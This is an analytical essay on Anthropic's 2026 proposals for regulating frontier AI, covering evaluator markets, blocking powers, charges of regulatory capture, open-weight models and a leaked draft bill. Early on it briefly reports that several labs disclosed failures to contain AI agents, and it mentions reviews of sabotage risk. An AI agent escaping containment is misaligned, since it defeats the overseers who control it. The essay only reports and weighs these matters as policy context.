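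Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, went too far when he wrote in *AI #173* that Anthropic's proposals "entirely ignore" the development and use of models inside a company (Mowshowitz, 2026). He was closer to the truth about the government's power to stop anything, because nothing in the framework would let it halt a training run. The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models, and limits on the use of models already deployed. A regulator could argue that these also apply inside a company, because the document elsewhere refers to "internal" deployment, but Anthropic never says so.

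The six months between reports also leave a gap, in which a company could finish training a model and use it for months on its own research before any outsider read about it. That gap became harder to dismiss over the summer. LawAI (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August.

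### Did Amodei play down loss of control?

In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that Anthropic was "back to softpedaling" after its franker report on self-improving AI. He counted five big sections on topics such as positive impact and democratic leadership, and one "throwaway line" on loss of control.

The phrase "loss of control" appears only once in Amodei's June essay, but he also mentions autonomous misbehaviour that could threaten humanity, says that serious risks of this kind may be close, and expects that some AI systems may come to resemble nuclear material. He doesn't explain how people might lose control of an AI or how likely he thinks it is, and instead refers readers to his January essay in a footnote.

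Mowshowitz had much the same complaint about the passages on civil liberties, where Amodei worries about people using AI to seize power but not about AI systems seizing it themselves. In a sympathetic commentary, *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha thought this emphasis was a strength and pointed out that even a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous if a government orders it to carry out mass surveillance.

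Soares's larger claim is that mild, carefully hedged essays keep the public calm. Amodei had lamented that people do not see the tsunami coming, and Soares thinks writing like this is part of the reason. There is little support for that in the reception of this essay. Most people never read it, and many of those who heard about it saw headlines about governments stopping dangerous AI, which are unlikely to keep people calm.

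Soares's point about Washington was better supported. People in the AI industry had told him they had to speak softly to avoid angering officials. After the directive of 12 June, he observed that officials were angry anyway, though he conceded they might have been angry whatever the companies had said.

A few hours before the essay appeared, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which discussed Anthropic's report of 4 June and an OpenAI post, accused Anthropic of being deliberately vague. According to ControlAI, both companies express concern to people who fear AI and promise speed to people who want more of it, without committing to anything. The accusation fits Amodei's essay less well, because he asks for a specific law that would bind his own company. But the essay makes no commitment on slowing development, which is what ControlAI cares about most.

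### Useful, but not enough

Mowshowitz thought all the policies in the essay would help a little, and he was grateful that Anthropic had worked out the details of its framework. But he called the essay "a step back in terms of real talk about our biggest problems".

Some of Mowshowitz's objections were practical. He approved of the framework's list of four risks but would add a general category for unforeseen dangers. He was also disappointed by the second half, which is about preparing society for attacks and accidents. It has pages of proposals on biology and hacking, from stockpiles of respirators to spare parts for the electricity grid, but one paragraph on loss of control and automated research, where Anthropic explains that the work is less mature. He thought governments should at least look for signs of these dangers and, if they had no better idea, stop whatever was causing them.

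Mowshowitz's most difficult question was about arbitrary power. The framework lists safeguards that lawmakers could choose from, such as requiring officials to go to court before they act, or letting them act only on specific violations and not on their own assessment of the risk. But an exception for "imminent catastrophic risks" would let officials impose a temporary measure first and defend it in court afterwards. Mowshowitz pointed out that the government had just treated Claude Fable 5 as that kind of emergency, when in his view there was no imminent danger.

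The framework would still have left Anthropic better off than it was in June, because a temporary order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. But an AI company can lose a lot of customers in a few weeks, so an administration could punish one before any judge ruled.

### Regulatory markets

Amodei uses the term "regulatory markets" for testing by private organisations that the government has authorised. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the company is not a neutral judge of it.

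*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a paper first released in 2023, starts from two problems. Legislators and officials struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. If they leave the technical standards to the industry instead, private companies make moral and political choices that should belong to people accountable to voters.

They propose that the government decide what results it wants, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving those results, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, lists these markets alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents. She argues that law has to write rules and also build institutions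 that can produce and apply them.

This appealed to Amodei, probably because he had worried since 2023 that a fixed list of requirements would soon be out of date. Anthropic's version is more cautious than Hadfield and Clark's, because its private bodies would examine a company and publish their opinion but leave enforcement to the state.

Companies could hire whichever regulator asks the least of them. Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discussed this "race to the bottom" in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode from February, along with the limits of softer forms of law when the risk is catastrophic. Besides its system for rating and assigning evaluators, Anthropic suggests paying them from a common industry fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs at AI companies.

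Those measures would reduce the temptation to be lenient, provided there were enough good evaluators to choose from, but they would not help the government identify the good ones. A city can judge its restaurant inspectors partly by how many diners fall ill. AI catastrophes should be very rare, so a careless evaluator and a strict one could both go years without one. The government would have to judge evaluators on the quality of their reasoning, which takes the expertise that regulatory markets are meant to let it buy from others.

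### How far do the comparisons with aeroplanes and drugs hold?

Ojha defends the comparison with aircraft by saying that nobody would let Boeing write an essay about its safety culture and then start boarding passengers. This is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but it is less useful for working out what the tests for an AI model would be.

An aircraft maker knows in advance what its design has to do. A wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Amodei's standard for AI is "unacceptable risks", and the framework's is a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm that remains after the company's safeguards. Neither document gives a number or a list of tests to pass, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same model should be on the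 market.

The evaluators would probably do work like METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's case about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and judged whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. It found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. The framework would require evaluators to assess much the same things. This work is valuable, but it is more like peer review of a scientific paper than a physical test of an aircraft wing.

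Mowshowitz described the plan as a "prior restraint licensing regime", meaning that companies would need permission before a release. Aircraft certification works that way. The framework is closer to grounding an aircraft, because evaluators review a company's reports at intervals and the agency steps in when it finds a violation.

Aircraft certification also deals mainly with accidents, and keeping hijackers off planes is a separate job. Two of Amodei's four risks, hacking and biological weapons, come largely from people who misuse a model on purpose, so its evaluators would have to anticipate tricks that nobody has tried yet. Amazon reported one such trick for Fable 5 within days of the model's release.

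Drug regulation is better suited to things that experts don't fully understand. Regulators can approve a medicine without knowing exactly how it works, as long as trials show that it helps more than it harms. But they approve it for particular illnesses, and a general AI model isn't limited to a few uses. They also weigh benefits against risks, whereas Amodei mentions only risks in his rule for blocking a model. That omission matters for a system like Mythos, because the ability that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps the software's owner fix it.

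Speed is another problem. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, while AI took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He complains that drug regulators are slow, two sections after naming drugs as a model for regulating AI. His position is consistent, because he distinguishes between AI and the medicines it may help discover, but he evidently wants an AI regulator to have a drug regulator's authority and work faster.

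In August, Kahn (2026) argued in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Kahn was answering Sacks's jibe about the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences. The argument is a good reply to the fear that rules would strangle the industry, but it leaves open whether anybody can test AI well enough yet.

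Anthropic calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young" and acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not exist. Yet it would make developers hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. Khan had criticised OpenAI's plan for listing duties that could work only in a certain order, with prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated. Anthropic does state its prerequisites. Although it suggests that lawmakers could begin with lighter enforcement and reconsider as the evaluators improve, six months is very little time to train, license and pay them.

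Historical precedent partly supports Amodei. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when engineers knew far less about why aeroplanes fail than they do now, and required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people. Lawmakers did not wait for the science to mature in either case. The standards improved afterwards, largely because investigators studied the crashes and the poisonings.

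A society can learn that way only if it can survive the accidents. Amodei seems to accept this when he writes that AI may soon need stricter rules than aircraft do, but he does not explain how a government would recognise that point early enough to act. Amadori's case for immediate restrictions on development depends on the belief that a government would recognise it too late.

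## Who accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it, and what did Amodei reply?

Amadori and other safety advocates thought Amodei had asked for too little, while other critics thought his rules would help Anthropic beat its competitors. David Sacks had been saying so since 2025, and the investor Gavin Baker made much the same argument in August 2026. Amodei replied to Baker on 15 August in a long post on X.

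Amodei had a good answer to the charge that his rules would crush start-ups and a partial answer about open-weight models. He said much less about whether Anthropic frightens people to get the rules it wants, or about how to stop a regulator from serving the companies it regulates. Critics often make these charges together and call them all regulatory capture, but a good reply to one may not answer the others.

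### The accusation before the essay

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia complained about lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had also suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose Amodei, because he wanted to stop it selling advanced chips to China.

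Sacks made the accusation famous that October, while he was still in charge of AI policy at the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a short essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Axios' *New AI battle* reported that the two sides were also fighting over state laws. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the moratorium failed in Congress, Anthropic supported California's SB 53. Axios wondered whether both sides were hypocritical, Sacks because he and his colleagues came from "monied tech interests", and Anthropic because it was raising billions to advance the technology it feared.

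The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, an accusation that had little to do with AI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was missing from Hoffman's list of responsible developers, endorsed Sacks in one word. Amodei then published a statement about "inaccurate claims", saying he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance about AI.

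In November Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. After Senator Chris Murphy posted about it in alarm, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that LeCun thought these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta had built its AI strategy around giving such models away.

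When these critics accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favoured it, in 2025, the company was asking only for transparency laws. Amodei called for a government power to block releases later.

### From June to July 2026

On the day the essay came out, the analyst Holger Mueller complained to SiliconANGLE of "the foul taste of a market leader", but he admitted that the motive was "difficult to prove" and saw a case for having ethical people lead the industry.

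Mueller also guessed that Amodei had published the essay on his personal website to protect Anthropic from a backlash. This is unlikely, because Anthropic published a page with the same title and a detailed legal framework alongside the essay.

Sacks repeated his accusation the next day without mentioning the essay, and two researchers at Fudan University made a similar one the following week. By mid-July, critics suspected Anthropic's rivals too. Axios reported that critics feared the plans of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei could lead to regulatory capture, because the three men's companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

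Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, made the charge against Amodei at greater length in a Washington Examiner opinion article on 24 July, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a maker of new drugs that designs an approval process too expensive for generic versions to reach the market. He said Amodei's programme had three "pillars": restrictions on open-source models, compulsory compliance rules and export controls on chips.

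The essay has no passage on open-weight models, so the first pillar is not really in it. Miller supports this pillar with Amodei's testimony to the Senate, in which he said open-weight models were "going down a very dangerous path". That testimony is older than the essay, which Miller himself says "builds on" it. Miller then quotes Arnaud Bertrand, whom he calls a French technologist, summing up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Miller gives no date for the joke and puts it straight after the testimony, so it can't safely be treated as a reaction to the June essay.

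The third pillar, chip controls, fits oddly into an argument about capture. Miller says the controls have failed because China responded by spending billions on its own chip industry. That may be a good reason to drop them, but it doesn't show that they help Anthropic. It would have been more relevant to argue that they keep chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### The "only private company in the world"

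In mid-August Gavin Baker appeared on "All-In", a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker is managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. He said several people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point".

Baker took the remark as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

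Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the story "completely false" and said that such a concentration of economic power was what the company feared most. Kahn reported that Sasha de Marigny, its chief brand and communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

Baker thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", but added that "multiple very serious people in Silicon Valley" had heard some version of the story and believed it because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging. This is a poor argument, because if the story is false, their belief in it shows only what they already thought of Amodei. Huang had also been telling them something similar since 2025.

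Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the remark. That is true of his 15 August post, but Baker had already thanked Douglas for the correction by then. Amodei replied instead to what Baker called the larger issue, his messages about risk and regulation.

### Would only large companies be able to afford the rules?

Miller argues that Anthropic has the staff to comply with complicated rules and a ten-person start-up does not. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He gave four examples:

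- SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million.
- SB 1047 also had an exemption. It was set lower, and Anthropic objected to that.
- The testing that Anthropic had recommended to the White House and to the Commerce Department's testing centre would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.
- Under Anthropic's preferred version of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about slowing AI development, only the very best models would slow down while others caught up.

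This answers the objection about the ten-person start-up. Amodei left out his best evidence, the exemption in Anthropic's own June framework. He also slightly overstated the exemption in SB 53, because that law puts some lighter duties on anyone who trains a large enough model, whatever their revenue.

His reply does less for mid-sized developers, which the rules would still cover.

Mueller's complaint that Anthropic wanted to "freeze the market" is about competition rather than cost. If a law held back only the best models, weaker developers would catch up and Anthropic would lose its lead. Amodei himself says that such a policy "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". But it would also stop a close rival from overtaking Anthropic by a wide margin. A cautious investor might prefer that to an unrestricted race, so the policy is less of a sacrifice than he suggests.

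### Would the rules shut out open-weight models?

Amodei had answered part of this accusation before Baker's podcast appearance. In his July statement, published through Anthropic, he wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

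Amodei called less capable open models "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But he would not accept that open models necessarily make AI safer or give defenders an advantage over hackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In August he said the right rules would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

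Anyone who claims Amodei wants to ban open-weight models is wrong about his stated position in 2026. But a law can leave these models legal and still be much harder on them than on closed ones. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The closed model might pass a test because its developer can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse, while the open one might fail because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. Amodei wants open models tested as they approach the frontier, but his August post doesn't explain what should happen in such a case. A strict rule would help Anthropic's business, even if it were also the right policy.

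Amodei also argued that open models spread power less than their supporters think. Running a powerful model takes a lot of chips, so he thinks publishing the weights mostly moves power to the chips' owners, who are roughly the same frontier companies, plus perhaps the hardware makers.

This has some merit, but a downloaded model gives its user more freedom than it implies. A business that has one can rent computers from several suppliers and move if one raises its prices, whereas a business that relies on Claude needs Anthropic to keep it available, as many customers had discovered in June.

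LeCun, who had by then left Meta, joined the August argument on the side of open models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report, he said society needs AI systems with a variety of values for the same reason it needs a variety of media. Amodei's point about chips does not answer this, because models that depend on the same chips can still have different values.

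Baker thought the matter was settled because nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed Huang's letter in favour of open models. But many signatories, like Nvidia, stood to gain from open models, so their signatures do little to settle the matter.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though both sell closed models. Axios wrote that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. Restrictions on open models would have helped all three companies, so commercial interest by itself does not explain why Anthropic was the only one of the three that did not sign.

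### Was the fear a sales technique?

Critics made two accusations about Anthropic's warnings that are hard to reconcile. Sacks and LeCun thought the warnings helped the company by scaring politicians into passing rules. Baker thought they hurt the whole industry by turning the public against AI, which strengthened opposition to new data centres. He asked Amodei to present a more positive image. Baker is a technology investor, so he had a financial interest in a more popular AI industry.

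Both could be right if Anthropic cared more about beating its rivals than about the industry's size, but that would have been a strange risk for a company about to sell its shares.

Amodei replied mainly to Baker. He agreed that the public dislikes AI and that this is a big problem, but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called the problem "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies and governments are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

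Amodei did not think "a glitzy marketing campaign" would help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises.

This explanation is plausible, but Amodei offered no surveys or other evidence for it. Distrust and warnings may also reinforce each other. Someone who already distrusts technology companies will presumably not be reassured when the head of one says his product could be as dangerous as nuclear material.

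Amodei also said that his essays give equal attention to risks and benefits, and that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, recalled Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. That prediction was about entry-level white-collar jobs, so Ma's version somewhat supports Amodei's complaint, though the original was still alarming. Ma added that Amodei had since toned down the prediction, and that Altman had similarly changed his message as both companies prepared to sell shares.

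Amodei's only reply to the accusation that he uses fear to win regulation was that honesty about risk is right in itself and damages public trust no more than ignoring risks people can already sense. This will not persuade a critic who doubts his honesty.

A report by The Information, a US technology publication, provides better evidence. It appeared in Chinese as Phoenix's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). At a private meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, a director suggested an advertising campaign about AI's benefits, such as the discovery of new drugs. Amodei immediately refused, saying that earlier companies had done this but that the question now was more about humanity's survival. He was apparently giving the same warning in private as in public, to people who would have preferred a cheerful advertisement, which makes it harder to believe that he invented the danger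 for effect.

During the 2026 World Cup, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones, while a narrator said people must ask the hard questions about AI. Amodei may well believe his warnings, but his company was still using fear in its marketing.

### Would power end up with one company and the state?

Baker saw only two ways to deal with a dangerous technology: let regulation concentrate it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians, or distribute it as widely as possible. He preferred wide distribution because he saw little reason in history to trust absolute power.

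Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, had raised a similar worry on 2 July. Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells software for building AI systems, so he too has an interest in a market with many developers. He was writing about Anthropic's decision to alter a model's behaviour without telling users, on which it reversed course after researchers objected. He objected less to the decision than to the way Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

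Amodei called Baker's two options "a false choice". He wrote that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, and that institutions at their best put power in "ideas rather than people". He also argued that AI would concentrate power even if governments did nothing, because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computation to train them. The companies that can spend the most therefore tend to stay ahead, and he thinks the right rules would limit what they can do with that advantage.

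Amodei had already said in a television interview in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

Konwinski's example arguably supports Amodei's case. If a company should not decide alone how its model treats users, someone outside the company needs the authority to check its decisions. The open science Konwinski favours can expose a bad decision but can't always reverse it.

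Sacks's objection is harder to answer. In a series of nine replies, he cited the economist George Stigler, who won a Nobel prize partly for his work on regulation. Stigler argued that industries typically obtain regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit, while the public, scattered and unorganised, gets little say. Sacks added that Anthropic had hired several of the Biden administration's AI officials and so knew this process well.

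The remark about hiring is weak, since former Biden officials were unlikely to have much influence in Trump's Washington. But Stigler's theory is a real problem for Amodei's comparison with courts. A court hears disputes of every kind, so no single industry has much chance to win over its judges, whereas an AI regulator would deal regularly with the same few companies and would probably hire many of its experts from them.

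Amodei does not explain in his post what would keep such a regulator independent, beyond saying that its processes should be "objective and fair". He also does not explain how to stop officials from using their power against a company they dislike, even though Anthropic had good reason to ask after the directive of 12 June.

### A "DMV for AI"

Sacks called the agency that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", alluding to the notoriously long waits at those offices. He predicted that models would queue for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He considered frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

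Delay is a fair worry, especially while so few people are qualified to test these models. But Sacks's objection that testing before release would turn an agency into a DMV also applied to his own side. The Trump administration was reportedly considering testing frontier models before release, and open-weight models as they neared the frontier. When Baker claimed that recent events had failed to produce the regulation Amodei wanted, Amodei disagreed and said he was "very supportive" of the administration's reported approach, though he would have to see the details. He also supported Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body.

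Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei in his newsletter on 18 August. He repeated a joke by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn conceded that SB 53 had made this less true in California. He argued that food safety rules may somewhat limit the number of restaurants, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000.

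He also admitted that large chains probably comply more easily than small restaurants and have more political influence, which is a mild version of Sacks's argument. Kahn thinks the public is better off with the rules anyway.

Kahn's restaurant example is a poor guide to how much competition would survive regulation in AI. Restaurants are fairly cheap to open, so a big city will have thousands under almost any rules. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so customers would notice if testing costs drove out even one. His other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It has become concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason.

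Kahn replied that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But labelling rules do not delay releases, and Sacks was worried about delays. A better example is that since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Those checks are largely about political content, so they are not the tests Amodei has in mind, but they make it hard to claim that Chinese developers can release whatever they like while American ones have to wait.

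## Do Anthropic's own proposals bear out the charge?

Sacks, Baker and Amodei argued in August, mostly about what Anthropic wanted. The company had already set out much of that in its Advanced AI Framework, and in October Politico published a draft bill that turned the framework into legal language.

The framework partly supports the charge that Anthropic's rules would hold back its competitors. The rules would most burden mid-sized companies and those that publish their model weights, and would hardly affect start-ups. The draft bill supports the charge less, because it would have been easier on every developer, including Anthropic.

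### What developers would have to do

Anthropic would apply its rules only to developers that exceed the compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these thresholds at least once a year. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, Anthropic thinks it may make sense to add a threshold based on what a model can do.

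A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and name the executive responsible for it. Every year it would have to certify to the agency that it had complied. It would also have to publish a "system card", a report on a model's abilities and test results, for any model on general release that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four risk areas, or that had materially weaker safeguards. It would have to produce risk reports every six months and report any serious incident within 15 days.

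The security duties go slightly further than those in Amodei's essay. The developer would have to guard against its own employees as well as outsiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses its tests had found. Employees would get an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and the developer could not retaliate against them for going to the authorities.

The agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, published no safety framework or failed to report an incident. Anthropic doesn't suggest amounts, but it wants the penalties to rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue.

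It is less definite about blocking. It offers lawmakers a menu, in which the agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from models already deployed, even with their safeguards working.

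The rules for choosing evaluators are also fairly loose. Within six months of the law's passage, a developer would have to hire at least one that was qualified, had no financial interest in the company and was free of major conflicts. The evaluator could publish its criticisms if it left out confidential information. But Anthropic proposes only "exploring" a licensing system, and says agencies "could" rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

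Anthropic is much firmer about state laws. It says Congress should override them only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, the federal law should displace state rules only on the subjects it covers, and obeying it would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

### Four imaginary firms

Suppose four firms have each trained a model above the compute threshold, and complying with the rules costs each firm $20 million a year, whatever its size. All the figures in the table, including the leading lab's revenue, are assumptions.

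| Firm | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? | $20 million as a share of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $65 billion | $30 billion | Yes, on both tests | 0.03% |
| Start-up | $60 million | $400 million | No | Nothing to pay |
| Firm just above the line | Just over $500 million | $700 million | Yes, on revenue | 4% |
| Large open-weight developer | $250 million | $4 billion | Yes, on spending | 8% |

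The capture argument fails for the start-up, the firm critics mention most often, because it is exempt and pays nothing. Without the exemption, the same $20 million would take a third of its revenue. Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue cutoff, which favours start-ups. In July 2025, PPC Land reported, the company proposed a cutoff of around $100 million for its transparency rules, so a firm earning $300 million would have had duties under that plan but would have none under the 2026 one. Anthropic may just have copied the $500 million cutoff that California had since chosen for SB 53, but a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to have copied that number.

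The capture argument is much stronger for the third firm, whose cost as a share of revenue is about 130 times the leading lab's. The leading lab would probably spend more than $20 million, because it releases more models and has more to protect, but even $200 million would be only 0.3% of its revenue.

The third firm may not make a profit, and if it does, 4% of revenue could be most of it. The framework also imposes these duties all at once, though a law could easily phase them in. A developer that earns $499 million has none of them but would have them all if it earned slightly more.

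Being behind the frontier doesn't help the third firm either. Its duty to publish a system card depends on whether a new model is better than the firm's own earlier ones, so it would have to document a model even if the leading lab already offered customers one that could do everything the new model could. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow the leaders and let others catch up, but this part of the framework doesn't do that.

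The rules are expensive for a mid-sized company to follow, but the fines for breaking them would be larger for bigger firms. If the agency fined each firm 1% of its revenue, the leading lab would pay $650 million and a firm just above the threshold would pay about $5 million.

The open-weight developer looks badly off in the table only because it gives away its best product. The $20 million is half of one per cent of its research budget. It would face a greater difficulty if the agency decided that one of its models was too dangerous.

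### Can anyone reverse the release of an open-weight model?

Anthropic's proposals bear out the charge only in part. The developer can remove its own download page, and the government can press cloud companies and model-sharing sites to stop offering copies. Most would probably comply, so the model would become less common, but the copies already downloaded would remain. The framework's duties fall on developers, so it gives the agency no authority over the hosting sites.

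The framework does not mention open-weight models, and it seems to be written for models that their makers can change or withdraw. Evaluators would review six-monthly reports, so much of the agency's evidence would concern models already in use. That is tolerable for a closed model, but testing an open one is useful only before publication. The tests would also have to include versions without safeguards, since users can remove them.

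One of the remedies would also affect the two kinds of company very differently. The agency could forbid a developer to deploy further covered models "until the developer corrects the violations". If the agency found that a released model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the leading lab could add safeguards or switch the model off, and then resume deploying models. The open-weight developer could do neither, so on a literal reading its ban would never end.

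This is the best argument in the framework for the capture charge, and the critics don't seem to have made it. The problem may well be an oversight. The agency "may" impose the ban but does not have to, and a sensible official would presumably accept a different correction. But Anthropic has competitors that publish their weights, so it had good reason to notice the problem and could have fixed it in a sentence or two.

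None of this makes it wrong to be stricter with open models before release. But a fair version of the policy would at least take into account how much danger the new model adds, because blocking an American release does little good when people can already download an equally capable model from elsewhere.

### Other evidence about Anthropic's motives

Lobbying spending is weak evidence of what a company wants from regulation. American companies must regularly report what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. The hostile ifeng column reported that Anthropic spent nearly $7 million over 18 months, or a little under $400,000 a month. That total is a columnist's figure, and it is small for a company that investors valued at $965 billion. It also doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic had reasons to lobby for chip controls, against preemption and, after February, about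 its quarrel with the Pentagon, and a company seeking weak rules could have spent as much as one seeking strict rules.

As Yao and Guo argued, Anthropic has a modest advantage because it already produces risk reports and system cards. But OpenAI and Google also publish safety reports on their new models, so Anthropic's advantage over its closest competitors is small.

The proposals would also burden Anthropic, which counts against the charge that they were meant to keep out competitors. A finding that its model is dangerous could stop sales of its main product, and the company with the most capable model is the most likely to face such a finding.

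Amodei's wish for lighter drug regulation fits a more cynical reading, that he wants strict rules for the AI market, where Anthropic competes, and lighter ones for the industries that buy its products. AI would be more useful to drug companies if regulators accepted its simulations in place of slow experiments, and AI companies could then charge them more. But every AI company that sells to drug makers would benefit, so lighter drug regulation would serve Anthropic's ordinary commercial interests without giving it special protection from rivals.

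Amodei could hold both views without a hidden motive, because he expects AI to bring sudden dangers that nobody has experience of handling.

### The draft bill

Politico published the draft on 16 October, after three people told it that Anthropic had been quietly showing the text to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company's spokesperson as saying the bill represents the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which the spokesperson called "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

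The draft bill was unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) described a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September and marked as confidential legal work. The findings section was empty, the penalties were blank, and the bill had several possible titles, including the AEGIS Act. Rijo treated the document's authorship as unverified because the word "Anthropic" does not appear in it. By then the company had confirmed that it was circulating the draft, as *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reported on 17 October.

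The draft kept the framework's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so it would cover more models. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. On most other points, the draft was weaker than what Anthropic had published in June.

| | Amodei's essay | Advanced AI Framework | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Qualified and independent, with licences and ratings as options | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
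| Who can block a model | The government | An agency, directly or through the courts | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Grounds for blocking | "Unacceptable risks" in four areas | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or poor evaluation | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| State laws | Not discussed | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strict as the framework | Overridden on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluations |
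| Later changes | Stronger measures if new dangers appear | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly wider rulemaking | No power for the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Most early coverage focused on the draft's thresholds for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. These figures come from California's SB 53, and Anthropic had already recommended, in a footnote to the framework, defining catastrophic risk in line with that law. But California uses them to determine which dangers a company must plan for and report, while the draft uses them for a much more serious step, deciding when the government may stop a product.

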